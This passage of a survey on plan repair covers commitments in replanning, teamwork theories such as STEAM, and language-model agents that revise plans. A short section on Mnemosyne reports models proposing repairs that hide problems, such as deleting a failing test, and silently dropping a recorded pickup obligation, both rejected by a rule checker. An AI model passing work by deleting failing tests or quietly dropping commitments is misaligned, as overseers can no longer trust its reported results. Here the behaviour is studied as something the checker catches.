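*c*(π′) = *c*(π) + the sum of *u*(*p*) for every soft goal that π misses

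Suppose the robot discovers the blockage at 9:40, each minute costs 1, and each broken promise costs 20.

| Plan | Minutes | Handover at bench 5 | Handover by 10:00 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 30 | Collect, 0 | Forgo, 20 | 50 |
| C | 10 | Forgo, 20 | Collect, 0 | 30 |
| D | 15 | Collect, 0 | Collect, 0 | 15 |

The planner picks plan D, even though it changes more of the old actions than plan B does. If the penalty for going to the wrong bench were less than 5, it would pick plan C, which might be right if the technician doesn't mind walking to bench 2. It wouldn't pick plan B under any penalties, because plan B takes longer than plan D and breaks a promise that plan D keeps.

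The robot doesn't need a specialised planner for this. Keyder and Geffner tested planners built for soft goals on 180 competition problems, and planners that only minimise cost on rewritten versions of the same problems. The best specialised planner solved 71, and the best cost-minimising planner solved 78. The 10:00 deadline does require a planner that tracks time, which classical planning leaves out.

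"Collect" checks only the state at the end of the plan. That works for the robot but not for the traveller, who by then will be in Los Angeles. Talamadupula and colleagues solve this by adding a permanent record, such as "met friend in Las Vegas", to the effects of some actions. The soft goal is then to have the record. They use the same technique for similarity, with records like "rode the lift", so a single planner can handle all three versions of the problem.

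### Does staying similar keep promises?

Promises need to be listed explicitly only if plans similar to the original often break them. *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning* tests whether they do in a simulated warehouse, where forklifts and transports take packages from shelves to packagers. Packages can fall off, and vehicles can break down and need a tow truck to take them to a garage for repair. The test used 48 problems, four for each number of packages from 1 to 12.

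In the experiment, four kinds of fact in the old plan counted as commitments: a forklift holding a package, a package being on a transport, a tow truck towing a vehicle, and a packager receiving a package. Each broken commitment had a penalty of 1. The same planner, SGPlan5, solved every version of each problem, with up to 90 minutes for each.

| Aim | Speed | Old actions kept | Commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
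| Plan afresh | Fastest, by orders of magnitude | Fewer than when staying similar | Not a good way to keep them |
| Stay similar | Very slow, even on small problems | Most | Generally broke the most |
| Honour commitments | Much slower than planning afresh | Fewer than when staying similar | Best of the three |

As expected, each version did best at what it was trying to do. But staying similar to the old plan generally broke more commitments than ignoring it altogether. The paper offers two explanations. The few actions that changed may have been the ones that created the commitments, and some of the actions that stayed may no longer have had the same result because the world had changed. Plan B shows how the second can happen, since it keeps the handover at bench 5 but does it too late.

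The results appear only as graphs, so it's hard to say how large the difference was. The count also gives every commitment equal weight, although a packager waiting for a package probably cares more about getting it than about which forklift picked it up. SGPlan may not have been a good choice of planner. Keyder and Geffner separately tested a version of it on 110 problems with soft goals, and it found the best plan in only 10, while Lama did so in 97 when given rewritten versions of the problems. Some commitments may therefore have been broken because of the planner rather than the aim it was given.

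Talamadupula (2014) also acknowledges, in *Planning Challenges in Human-Robot Teaming*, that the experiment used only one type of problem and added each disruption to the starting state instead of interrupting a plan partway through. The timings are weak evidence about repair algorithms, because the planner didn't reuse any of the work done to produce the old plan.

### Reusing what the old plan had booked

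Babli and colleagues point out that listing commitments is difficult in practice, because the agent has to publish its plan before carrying it out and the other agents have to reply with everything they want it to preserve. Their own method is meant for agents that share very little information. It assumes that others are most likely to be relying on the things the old plan used, such as a van or a key, and tries to reuse them.

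They call their measure *plan commitment distance*, but "resource distance" is a clearer name here, because the measure doesn't include any actual promises. It compares each new action *a*′ with the old action *a* that it most resembles:

δ(*a*′, π) = the smallest value of 1 − shared(*a*′, *a*) / total(*a*′, *a*)

"Shared" is the sum of 1 for each object that appears in both actions, 0.5 for each object replaced by another of the same type, and 1 if both actions are of the same kind, such as loading. "Total" is the number of distinct objects and kinds of action in the pair. The resource distance between two plans is the average of δ over the new plan's actions.

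For example, suppose a plan has five actions, all involving truck 0 and driver 0, and the truck becomes unavailable. One new plan uses truck 2 with the same driver, and another uses truck 2 with a different driver. Fox's plan distance is 10 for both, because every action has changed. The resource distance is 0.27 for the first and 0.46 for the second, so by that measure the plan that keeps the driver is closer to the original.

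A longer example shows why this might help somebody else. Agent A is taking a package to a city by van and has announced that the van will be there at time 500. Agent B plans to use the van after that to reach a village where trucks can't go. Then A's driver becomes unavailable, and the van turns out to be in another village nearby. A new driver is available, and there are two ways to continue:

| A's new plan | Actions | Plan distance | Resource distance | Effect on A | Effect on B |
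|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a truck that is already there | 5 | 10 | 0.57 | No delay | Loses 368 time units fetching the van |
| Fetch the van first | 9 | 14 | 0.40 | 88 time units late | None |

A planner that tries to keep as many actions as possible would choose the truck, which leaves B without the van.

Babli and colleagues built this measure into a planner called C-TFLAP. Minimising resource distance alone sometimes gave needlessly long plans, because extra actions that resembled the old ones lowered the average. C-TFLAP therefore alternates between searching for a low resource distance and for a short plan.

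They compared it with replanning from scratch and with LPG-adapt, the repair program that tries to stay close to the old actions. They ran 60 trials with two agents each, split equally among three domains. In logistics the agents shared vehicles, in rovers they shared cameras and sampling tools, and in navigation one robot relied on the other to unlock doors. In each trial the first agent's plan failed, and they recorded what happened to both agents after the first agent made a new plan.

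| Domain | Result | Replanning | LPG-adapt | C-TFLAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | Trials in which B's plan failed | 17 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| | Average time lost by A | 35 | 54 | 134 |
| | Average time lost by B | 416 | 746 | 95 |
| Rovers | Trials in which B's plan failed | 12 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| | Average time lost by A | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| | Average time lost by B | 14 | 16 | 2 |
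| Navigation | Trials in which B's plan failed | 13 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| | Average time lost by A | 20 | 20 | 65 |
| | Average time lost by B | 333 | 333 | 0 |

With C-TFLAP, the first agent lost more time and the second lost much less. Their combined loss was smaller on average in all three domains, but replanning would have done better in 9 of the 60 trials. Babli and colleagues explain that reusing the same resources wastes time when no other agent needs them.

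The failure counts are better evidence than the times. Both agents used the same method in each trial, so the second agent's lost time also depends on how well the method repaired that agent's own plan. This probably explains some of the large difference in lost time between replanning and LPG-adapt in logistics, where the second agent's plan failed about equally often with both methods.

Even the failure counts are limited evidence, because Babli and colleagues designed the domains so that one agent's choice of resources could disrupt the other. Each method also ran on a different planner, so the results don't isolate the effect of the measure. The trials show that reusing resources can protect another agent when that agent needs those resources, but they don't measure how often this happens elsewhere.

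The delivery robot is a case where it doesn't work. The table below assumes that each action lists only the places and objects involved, and that all places have the same type.

| Plan | Plan distance | Resource distance | Right bench? | On time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 4 | 0.15 | Yes | No |
| D | 6 | 0.25 | Yes | Yes |
| C | 8 | 0.45 | No | Yes |

Both measures favour plan B, because neither includes the time of the handover.

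### What similarity might still protect

The best argument for measuring plan similarity is that people often don't record who is relying on what. A program can calculate plan distance from the two plans alone, but to count broken promises it needs a list of the promises made, and any such list is likely to be incomplete.

Suppose a cleaner has looked at the robot's original route and decided to mop the ramp at 9:50, when no robot should be there, but nobody has told the planner. If the planner's list contains only the promises to the technician, it will choose plan D and send the robot across the wet floor. A planner that stayed close to the old route would choose plan B and avoid the ramp. This protection is partly luck, because someone could just as easily have planned to mop corridor B.

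Similarity also has uses that don't depend on promises. Fox and colleagues argue that stability is valuable in itself, partly because it makes less work for people watching the plan. *The Metrics Matter!* also accepts that a smaller change is easier to communicate and explain. It adds that if the planner's description of the world is incomplete, each change may need more simulation to check that it works. Keeping an action that engineers have already tested avoids some of that checking.

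The trials by Babli and colleagues also provide some evidence about unrecorded reliance, since the first agent had no list of what the second one needed. The second agent's plan failed in 42 of the 60 trials when the first agent replanned, in 41 when it used LPG-adapt to try to keep its old actions, and in 19 when it tried to keep its old resources. Trying to keep the old actions therefore gave almost no protection. This is one experiment, in domains designed to show the importance of resources, and LPG-adapt doesn't always find the closest plan, but the results give little support to the idea that keeping actions protects people by default.

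An agent can pursue both aims at once. Talamadupula and colleagues' method allows penalties for broken promises and for dropped actions in the same problem. The robot's plan B drops two old actions, plan D drops four and plan C drops five. If the penalty for each dropped action is *s*, the totals are 50 + 2*s* for plan B, 15 + 4*s* for plan D and 30 + 5*s* for plan C. Plan D has the lowest total until *s* reaches 17.5, which is nearly as much as the penalty for breaking a promise. A small penalty for dropping actions can decide between plans that are otherwise about equally good, without making the robot late. Talamadupula leaves open how to set such penalties, but suggests that for satellites they might come from simulations and records of past operations.

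## Repairing a team's plan

The repair methods described so far assume that one program has the whole plan. In a team, the agent that discovers a problem may have only its own part of the plan. Suppose two robots share the delivery. Robot 1 drives the box through corridor A and puts it in the lift. Robot 2 waits at the lift door on the upper floor, takes the box out and drives it to bench 5. If the technician cancels the order and only robot 1 receives the message, robot 1 can stop work, but robot 2 will keep waiting for a box that isn't coming.

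### The duty to tell the others

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque dealt with this problem in their theory of *joint intentions*. *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (Tambe, 1997) repeats their comparison between ordinary traffic and a convoy. Drivers in ordinary traffic coordinate by obeying the signs, but they don't have a common goal as drivers in a convoy do.

According to the theory, a team is jointly committed to a goal when three conditions hold:

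1. The members mutually believe that they haven't achieved the goal yet.
2. They mutually know that they all want to achieve it.
3. Until they mutually know that the goal is achieved, impossible or irrelevant, they mutually believe that each member is either still pursuing it or, having privately found out that it is over, is committed to making this known to the rest.

*Mutual belief* means that everyone believes something, believes that the others believe it, and so on. The third condition allows robot 1 to abandon the box once it learns of the cancellation, but robot 1 must then make sure that robot 2 finds out. It doesn't have to send a message if both robots are watching a screen that shows the cancellation.

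One member proposes the goal and the others confirm or refuse. The joint commitment exists only if all of them confirm, but even before then, anyone who has proposed or confirmed the goal must report that it is over if they discover this, and must resend any message that doesn't get through.

### When a message is worth sending

Tambe turned the theory into STEAM, a set of about 300 general rules for teamwork. Tambe's simulated helicopter pilots had followed coordination plans written case by case, and these kept failing in unexpected ways. In one exercise, the commander finished an attack and flew home without the rest of the company. In another, a scout crashed into a hillside and the others waited indefinitely for its report.

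A STEAM agent keeps a private record of the world and its own copy of the *team state*, which holds what the team mutually believes. It can end a team activity only by updating the team state. If its private record shows that the activity is over but the team state doesn't, it has a reason to broadcast this to the team. The message also includes whatever the team needs for the next step. For example, a pilot who sees a tank on the route tells the others to stop following the route and gives the tank's position and direction so they can avoid it.

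Broadcasting everything would be expensive, and in a battle it would be dangerous. STEAM therefore sends a message only if

τ × *C*ₘ > *C*

where τ is the probability that the others don't already know, *C*ₘ is the cost of the confusion if they don't, and *C* is the cost of the message. Suppose a message costs 1 and robot 2's pointless wait would cost 30. Robot 1 should report the cancellation even if there is only a 10% chance that robot 2 hasn't heard, because 0.1 × 30 is 3. In good visibility, the pilots don't announce that they have reached a point on their route, since the others can see this and confusion would cost little. They do announce tanks. The others have probably seen them too, but a mistake could be disastrous.

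Sometimes an agent isn't sure that the activity is over, and a false alarm has a cost of its own. If δ is the probability that the activity really is over and *C*ₙ is the cost of interrupting the team for nothing, the rule becomes

δ × τ × *C*ₘ > *C* + (1 − δ) × *C*ₙ

Suppose robot 1 thinks there is a 20% chance that the order has been cancelled, robot 2 can't have heard, and the penalty for a false alarm is 10. The left side is 6 and the right side is 9, so robot 1 shouldn't announce a cancellation. It can instead send a weaker message that the delivery is under threat, without telling robot 2 to stop.

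In practice, STEAM uses only the values low, medium and high, and its developers supply the costs. To estimate τ, it assumes that agents in the same place can perceive the same things, which would be a poor assumption for robots with different sensors.

Tambe compared STEAM with a "cautious" team that always communicated and a "reckless" team that did so only when the stakes were high. The cautious team sent at least 10 to 20 times as many messages, and the simulation could not run it in real time with more than six helicopters in the attack mission. The reckless team got stuck on the way to the battle, but it succeeded in a transport mission with only one or two messages, far fewer than STEAM used. When Tambe made the transport helicopters reach the meeting point late, the STEAM team coped but the reckless team didn't. Much of the communication was therefore useful only when something went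 wrong.

### Replacing a lost team member

STEAM determines whether a loss matters from how the activity depends on its members. The designer can specify that the activity needs every role, that any one of several roles is enough, or that one role depends on another. Helicopters flying in formation, for instance, all depend on the leader.

If a loss makes the activity impossible, the repair itself becomes a joint activity, so the members have the same duty to report how it turns out. They go through four steps:

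1. Each member looks for an agent or subteam, possibly itself, that could take over the missing role.
2. It rules out any candidate whose present duties are critical to the team.
3. A remaining candidate takes the role and announces this to the team.
4. The new holder drops any old duties that conflict with the role.

If no candidate is suitable, the team jointly declares a complete failure, and the helicopters fly home together. STEAM couldn't replace the scout that hit the hillside, but it kept the others from waiting forever.

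This procedure protects only the promises considered critical. Anyone relying on a less important duty must infer from the announcement of the new role that the old role has ended. STEAM also has no way to negotiate, so a team leader settles any disagreement.

Tambe reused all of STEAM's rules in the transport mission but only 38% of them in a simulated football team. The players often failed to notice their teammates' mistakes, such as a missed pass, so the rules for repairing the team were of little use.

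### Making a new joint plan with fewer messages

STEAM can reassign a role, but it relies on ready-made plans for the work itself. *Decentralized Multi-agent Plan Repair in Dynamic Environments* (Komenda, Novák and Pěchouček, 2012) looks at how a team can produce a new plan without a central planner. The paper is concerned with teams such as underwater vehicles, which can carry powerful computers but have to communicate by sound. Nebel and Koehler showed that repair isn't guaranteed to save computing time, but for a team like this, sending fewer messages may matter more.

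Their planner distinguishes between public and private actions. An action is *public* if it involves facts that another agent's actions also involve, such as whether the box is in the lift. Driving through corridor A is *private* to robot 1. The agents first exchange messages to agree on a sequence of public actions. Each agent then fills the gaps with its own private actions. If any agent can't, the team tries a longer public sequence.

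*Back-on-track repair* uses this planner to return to the old plan:

1. List the states that the team would have passed through if nothing had gone wrong.
2. Find the shortest joint plan from the current state to any of them.
3. Follow the old plan from there.

*Lazy repair* leaves the new planning until the end:

1. Go through the rest of the old plan, keeping each action that will still be possible and replacing the others with doing nothing.
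2. Work out what state this will leave the team in.
3. Plan from that state to the goal, and add the new actions to the end.

If something else fails before the team has finished the old actions, *repeated lazy repair* replaces the ending it added to the plan. The team can therefore first carry out every old action that still works, then plan a new ending only once.

If somebody takes the box from robot 1 in corridor A and puts it back on the shelf, back-on-track repair has robot 1 fetch the box and return to a point in the original plan. With lazy repair, robot 1 drives to the lift and then robot 2 drives from the lift to bench 5, both without the box, before they start again. These trips are pointless with one box, but if the robots had 50 boxes to deliver, the other 49 could arrive in the meantime.

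Lazy repair can also leave the team in a state from which it can't reach the goal, so Komenda and colleagues advise caution when actions are irreversible. Back-on-track repair finds a plan whenever replanning would, because the original goal is one of its possible targets. However, it plans to restore a complete state, whereas PLANEX's kernels list only the facts that the remaining actions need. Complete states make long goals, which the planner in the experiments handled poorly, and this put back-on-track repair at a disadvantage.

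The experiments compared both methods with replanning from scratch:

| Test | Need for coordination | Messages compared with replanning |
|---|---|---|
| Logistics, failed actions | Frequent | 59% with back-on-track repair, 43% with repeated lazy repair |
| Logistics, random changes to the state | Frequent | No saving |
| Rovers, failed actions | Only at the end | About the same |
| Satellites | None | More |

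In the first test, both repair methods also roughly halved the planning time. The agents carried out slightly fewer steps on average, although in the worst cases they carried out about 30% more. The advantage disappeared when random changes replaced failed actions, even if each change removed only one fact and added another. Such a change can put a truck in a different city, which takes the team further from its old plan than a failed action does.

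These results come from small problems. The planner was so slow that no plan had more than two points of coordination. The message count also covers only messages sent during planning. A central simulator detected the failures, so the agents didn't have to tell one another about them, which is the part of the problem that STEAM addresses.

### Ways out of a promise

Under joint intentions, an agent can drop a goal only when it is achieved, impossible or irrelevant. Other approaches let an agent transfer a commitment to another agent or pay to be released from it.

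Munindar Singh and others treat a promise as a record that two parties share. *Collaboration Contracts for Cross-Organizational Industrial Agents* (2026) lists its four parts: a debtor, a creditor, an antecedent (the condition that brings the promise into force) and a consequent (what the debtor must then bring about). For example, robot 1, the debtor, might promise robot 2, the creditor, to have the box in the lift by 9:50 if robot 2 is at the upper lift door by then.

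In Singh's scheme, the debtor can cancel the promise or delegate it to a new debtor. The creditor can release the debtor or assign the benefit to someone else. If robot 1 breaks down, it can delegate the job to robot 3, and robot 2 can see from the record that robot 3 is now responsible. The creditor can't rely much on a promise that the debtor can cancel freely, so the designer also has to specify when cancelling is allowed and what the debtor then owes, such as early notice.

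Edmund Durfee and Satinder Singh consider promises whose outcome is uncertain. Robot 1 might promise that the box will be in the lift by 9:50 with a probability of at least 90%. It keeps this promise by acting in a way that gives the box that chance, even if bad luck then makes the box late. Robot 2 can use the probability to decide whether to rely on the promise. If going to the lift saves robot 2 ten minutes when the box is there and wastes five when it isn't, the trip saves 8.5 minutes on average at a probability of 90% but loses half a minute at 30%. A single delivery, late or on time, doesn't show whether robot 1 kept its promise. Checking that requires knowing what robot 1 did and what the chances of success were at the time.

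A team can also allocate subtasks by auction. In the Contract Net Protocol, one agent announces a task, others bid for it, and the announcer awards it to one of them. Tuomas Sandholm and Victor Lesser studied contracts that either side can leave by paying an agreed penalty. Suppose robot 1 wins the job of bringing the box to the lift by bidding 15 against robot 3's 20. Robot 1 then finds corridor A blocked, which raises its costs to 35. If it carries on, it loses 20. If it withdraws and robot 3 takes over at its original price, the announcer pays 5 more but receives the penalty. Any penalty between 5 and 20 therefore leaves both sides better off than if robot 1 had carried on. However, an agent that wants to leave may wait, hoping the other side will withdraw first and pay the penalty.

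### Undoing actions in teams of language-model agents

Teams of language-model agents often act on the outside world, for example by booking hotels, and removing a booking from the plan doesn't cancel it. Database researchers faced a similar problem with long-running jobs. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the *saga*, which divides a job into steps and pairs each with a *compensating action* that reverses its effects. If the fourth step fails, the program reverses the third, then the second, then the first.

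*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies this idea to language-model agents. It keeps a log of what the agents have done and a graph of which operations depend on which. In one example, agents book a flight to Berlin, a hotel, a train to Cologne, another hotel and a flight home. If a booking fails, SagaLLM uses the graph to determine which other bookings to cancel, then replans only the affected part of the trip. Separate agents check the new plan, because a model can overlook constraints that appeared much earlier in a long conversation.

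*REALM-Bench* (Geng and Chang, 2025) describes eleven planning problems, some of which include disruptions. In one, friends have to run errands and reach a wedding by 3:00 for photographs. At 1:00, an accident triples travel times to and from the airport. DeepSeek R1 responded by sending a driver, Pat, to the airport at 1:00, although Pat had arrived there at 12:40. A log of completed actions would rule out that mistake. Claude 3.7 didn't update Pat's driving time.

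These examples show why a log could help, but they are weak evidence that SagaLLM works. Chang and Geng present sample schedules from the standalone models and explain how SagaLLM would avoid the errors, but they give no success rates. They also write that only SagaLLM handled the traffic alert correctly, yet they describe the schedule from another model, OpenAI's o1, as feasible. SagaLLM's rule is to multiply the remaining travel time by the delay factor. For a 40-minute drive that began ten minutes before the alert, this gives 10 + 3 × 30 = 100 minutes, the same as in o1's schedule. SagaLLM would also check whether Pat had already passed the accident and so would face no delay.

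In *ALAS* (Chang and Gerng, 2025), each agent has a partner that handles its failures, first by retrying, undoing or delaying the affected work and then by reordering nearby tasks. ALAS also penalizes moving work that is already in progress, and stops reordering when the penalty exceeds the benefit. In a small factory example, a machine broke down for three time units in a 19-unit schedule. Delaying the affected jobs lengthened the schedule to 26 units, and reordering shortened it to 22.

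Chang and Gerng ran each test ten times. In a family-dinner problem, the father's flight is three hours late, and the family must rearrange its airport pickups and still eat at 6:00. ALAS succeeded in all ten runs, while DeepSeek and Claude failed in seven. ALAS also succeeded every time in a ride-sharing problem where one passenger cancelled and another appeared.

The comparison doesn't show how much of ALAS's advantage came from local repair. ALAS also had several specialised agents, a separate checker and a permanent memory, while the other models each worked from a prompt. A fairer test would compare ALAS with a version that has the same agents, memory and checker but replans from scratch. The models date from early 2025, so their failure rates are a poor guide to those of current models.

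Chang and Geng (2026), in *Mnemosyne*, come closer to isolating the effect of repair. They simulated a machine breakdown in six factory schedules and compared local repair with recalculating all the unfinished work:

| | Local repair | Recalculation |
|---|---|---|
| Operations changed (average) | 7.2 | 59.8 |
| Jobs affected (average) | 1.8 | 8 |
| Change in total schedule length (median) | 0 | 654 time units shorter |

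Local repair did better on a combined score that penalized every disturbance, but Chang and Geng chose the penalties. A factory that cared mainly about finishing early would recalculate the schedule instead. The test also used a separate scheduling program, so it doesn't measure how well language models repair schedules.

The same researchers developed SagaLLM, ALAS, Mnemosyne and REALM-Bench (the ALAS paper spells Geng's name "Gerng"), so independent tests would be valuable. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) objects that SagaLLM relies on language-model prompts for some operations, so the recovery process can itself contain invented information.

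Compensating actions have limits even when the software works as intended. Cancelling a hotel room may cost a fee, and nobody can unsend an email. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that a compensating action is a separate operation, which needs its own permissions and can fail. A local log may also not show what happened. A booking site may return an error even though it made the booking, so an agent that simply tries again could end up with two rooms. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, found that only 27 of the 435 works it examined had any way to roll back changes.

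Some repairs will fail whatever the system does. *Dittany* (2026) describes a system that repairs the affected subtasks and keeps results that have passed its checks. When it has no promising repair left, it reports the results it kept and the unmet conditions instead of repeating a failed repair.

### Which promises a program can check

A log of actions doesn't necessarily include what the agents have promised. The ALAS paper acknowledges that replanning in its ride-sharing problem may mean withdrawing pickup times already promised to passengers. REALM-Bench's version of the problem scores a plan on whether passengers reach the airport on time and how far the vehicles drive, so a plan could change every promised pickup time without lowering its score.

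Mnemosyne records some obligations explicitly. Language models can propose changes, but an ordinary program checks each proposal against a set of rules before it takes effect. In Chang and Geng's example, another family dinner, a model rearranges the drivers after a delay and silently drops the trip to collect the grandmother. The program rejects the new plan because it omits a recorded obligation.

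The program also rejects repairs that only hide a problem, such as deleting a failing test. In one set of trials, a system without this rule accepted 20 such repairs and Mnemosyne accepted none. In another trial, four language models proposed 40 responses to disruptions, and the program rejected 16. It accepted no proposal that broke its rules, as expected of a working checker. The rejections are more informative because they show how often the models' suggestions were unusable. The program enforces only the rules it is given, so it can't protect the grandmother unless someone writes a rule about her.

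Each of Mnemosyne's obligation records includes what triggers it, what should happen next, how to compensate if necessary, and when it expires, but the listed fields don't include who made the promise or who is relying on it. Without those, a program can detect that the pickup has disappeared from the plan but not whether the grandmother agreed to take a taxi. Singh's records include both, as debtor and creditor, and programmers have built tools around them. One such tool, 2COMM, tracks the commitments between agents and monitors whether the agents comply.

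Some designs avoid promises between agents. In *Kaer* (2026), a central program called an orchestrator holds the plan and assigns each subtask to one agent, and the agents can't message each other directly. This makes it easier to find everything a change affects, but promises to people outside the system still need a record.

*GenCoord* (2026) takes a more direct approach for pairs of language-model agents that each have private information. The agents' proposals become explicit commitments, and the software checks whether the agents carry them out, scoring this separately from success at the original task. In the delivery example, if robot 1 left robot 2 waiting at the lift and itself took the box up the ramp to the technician, it would fail the commitment check but succeed at the task.

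## How language-model agents revise their plans

A language model revises a plan by reading the text in its context and writing more text. The designer therefore controls a revision mainly by choosing what the model reads after a failure and how much of the old plan its answer can replace. Many agents combine two or more of these designs:

| Design | What the model reads after a failure | What it can change | What stays |
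|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one step at a time | Everything it has done and read so far | The next action | The history, but no separate plan |
| Write a plan, then rewrite the rest | The current situation, the history and the old plan | The remaining steps, or the whole plan | Finished work |
| Start again with a lesson | The task and a few lessons from earlier attempts | Everything | The lessons |
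| Edit a task list | The history and the list | Any item or its status | Items it leaves alone |
| Use other software | An error report from a checker or planner | The plan, or the description of the problem | Whatever the software protects |

### Choosing one step at a time

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, let a language model produce two kinds of output: actions, which affect the outside world, and thoughts, which are only text. Before each choice, the model reads a context made up of all its earlier observations (*o*) and outputs (*a*):

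*c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ)

The agent keeps any plan it has in its written thoughts. The delivery robot might write that it will take corridor A to the lift, drive off, and then read that the corridor is blocked. If its next thought is to try corridor B, it has revised the plan just by writing that thought. Nothing deletes the earlier thought or marks it as out of date, so both versions of the plan influence later choices. A person can also change what the agent does by editing one of its thoughts.

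ReAct succeeded more often than agents trained for the tasks, by 34 percentage points in a household text game and 10 in a simulated online shop. But when Yao and colleagues examined 50 failed attempts at answering questions using Wikipedia, they attributed 47% to faulty reasoning, including frequent cases in which the model got stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. In another 23%, a search found nothing useful and the model then had trouble changing direction.

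*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) finds that ReAct's successes came from worked examples in the prompt that closely resembled the task, not from mixing reasoning with action. The original results are therefore weak evidence that writing thoughts helps a model revise its plan. Later designs often kept the ReAct loop anyway and added a plan, a memory or a checker.

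### Rewriting the rest of the plan

An agent that writes its plan in advance has an explicit plan to revise. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, the model first lists subgoals, such as filtering products by price, and then chooses the clicks and typing for each one. After each subgoal, a language model judges whether the web page shows the intended result. If a subgoal keeps failing, the planning model uses the current state and the history to decide whether the old plan is worth repairing. It then writes either new subgoals from that point or a new plan.

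The study used 104 tasks on live websites and allowed one round of replanning. The main model was gpt-5-nano. This table compares its plans with plans based on experts' annotations:

| | Prose, before | Prose, after | PDDL, before | PDDL, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human steps matched perfectly | 60.6% | 56.1% | 67.7% | 59.0% |
| Human steps matched in part | 5.7% | 6.1% | 7.4% | 6.9% |
| Human steps split into smaller ones | 29.5% | 33.8% | 22.7% | 19.6% |
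| Human steps missing | 4.2% | 4.0% | 2.2% | 14.5% |
| Agent's steps with no human counterpart | 29.4% | 35.0% | 15.4% | 15.4% |

The revised prose plans had more small steps and more steps that no human plan contained. The fall in matching prose steps mentioned earlier, from 79.6% to 65.0%, comes from the paper's text, but the paper's table starts from 70.6%. The table's figure fits the 29.4% of steps with no counterpart, so the real fall was probably about six points. The PDDL plans left out more human steps after replanning, but the agent may have already finished some of these and no longer needed to plan them.

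Replanning still raised the share of both tasks and subgoals completed. Exploring the websites first may well have helped, as the paper suggests, but there are two other possible reasons. Each plan is scored on its own subgoals, and smaller subgoals are easier to complete. Replanning also gave the agent more chances to act, and the study didn't compare it with a second attempt at the old plan.

A better plan had limited value for these agents. When gpt-5-nano received the human plans, it completed every subgoal in only 38.5% of them and succeeded at 36.4% of the tasks. About a third of its actions changed nothing on the page, and 10.4% of failures involved repeating the same action more than three times. With the human plans, claude-haiku-4.5 succeeded at 29.2% of tasks and gemini-flash-2.5 at 17.3%. The Gemini model also gained very little from replanning. All three are small, cheap models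 from 2025, so these rates are weak evidence of how the best agents of late 2026 perform.

### Starting again with a written lesson

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that uses a failed attempt to prepare for another try at the whole task. An evaluator, which can be a simple rule or a language model, decides whether an attempt has failed. The model then reads the record of the attempt and writes down what it should have done differently. The environment returns to its starting state, and the agent tries again with the lesson in its context. The agent usually keeps only one to three lessons, because the models of the time couldn't read very long texts.

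Shinn and colleagues tested this on 134 tasks in the same household game. A rule ended an attempt if the agent took more than 30 actions or repeated an action more than three times with the same result. The agent solved 130 tasks over 12 rounds of retrying when it had lessons, but stopped improving after six or seven rounds when it did not. Since both versions could start again, this is better evidence about the lessons than the web study is about replanning. Lessons were especially useful when the agent assumed it was holding an object it had never picked up, then took many further actions based on that mistake.

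A short lesson can be more useful than a full record of the last attempt. In a question-answering test, writing a lesson improved accuracy by eight percentage points more than just showing the model that attempt.

This design requires the task to be reset between attempts, which isn't always possible. A programmer can restore a folder of code and run the tests again, but a delivery robot can't start again from the shelf at 9:40 with its box and its full twenty minutes. The design also doesn't try to preserve any of the old plan, so any similarity between attempts is incidental. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes a version that may suit continuous work better, because it evaluates the agent after each action rather than after each attempt. This version stores at most three lessons and drops the oldest to make room for a new one.

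### Editing a visible task list

Coding agents brought back the written plan in a simple form. *Initial planning tool (#1753)*, a code change to OpenAI's coding agent Codex, added a tool called `update_plan`. The instructions tell the model to start with a short list of one-sentence steps, give each a status, and keep the list up to date. The model is also told not to list anything it can't do itself, such as merging its changes into a project.

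Anthropic's Claude Code has had two kinds of to-do list. With the older `TodoWrite` tool, according to Anthropic, the model replaces the whole list at every call, so it can drop a step by not copying it. With the newer Task tools, the model can read the list back, and it creates or updates one item at a time, which leaves the others unchanged. Both kinds of list, like other prose plans, omit the conditions that each step needs.

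These lists are becoming less common. Anthropic's *todo tracking* page states that newer models keep track of multi-step work without a written list. The todo tools are on by default only for Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models. For newer models, Anthropic recommends turning them on only if another program needs to log or display the agent's progress. According to *The `update_plan` Tool Goes Opt-In* (2026), an article by a Codex user, OpenAI's tool has also become optional. The newest coding agents may therefore have less explicit plans than the ones they replaced.

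A list can still help when the context fills up. Agents on long jobs replace the earlier conversation with a summary, a process called *compaction*, and the summary may leave out parts of the plan. A guide for Claude Code users, *Drive multi-step work through a task list, not the conversation*, warns that the agent may then repeat finished steps or forget ones it hasn't reached. According to the `update_plan` article, Codex gives the model a summary of the plan along with the compaction instructions. Both sources are users' accounts of how the tools behave, and neither measures how often compaction damages a plan.

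Summaries can also omit promises. A summary of the robot's work might mention the box, the technician and the blocked corridor but leave out bench 5 and 10:00. The agent could then choose plan C and go to bench 2, with no record that this was wrong.

### Rewriting the whole plan or only part of it

The designer also has to decide how much of the plan to give the model for revision. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* tested this with plans drawn as graphs, in which each subtask passes its results to later ones. The researchers took 200 correct plans and introduced single faults to make 1,150 broken ones, each with an instruction describing the fix. GPT-4o then revised the plans in four ways:

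| Method | Model reads | Model writes | Usable revisions | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rewrite | The whole plan | The whole plan | 100% | 84.0% |
| Local rewrite | The selected part | The selected part | 97.6% | 54.5% |
| Local rewrite with context | The whole plan | The selected part | 98.6% | 65.7% |
| List of edits | The whole plan | Edits for a program to apply | 78.8% | 55.3% |

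The last column covers only the mathematics problems, where the researchers ran the revised plans and checked the answers. It excludes unusable revisions, so it especially overstates how well the list of edits performed. That method often failed because each edit depends on the ones before it, so an early mistake can make the later edits wrong.

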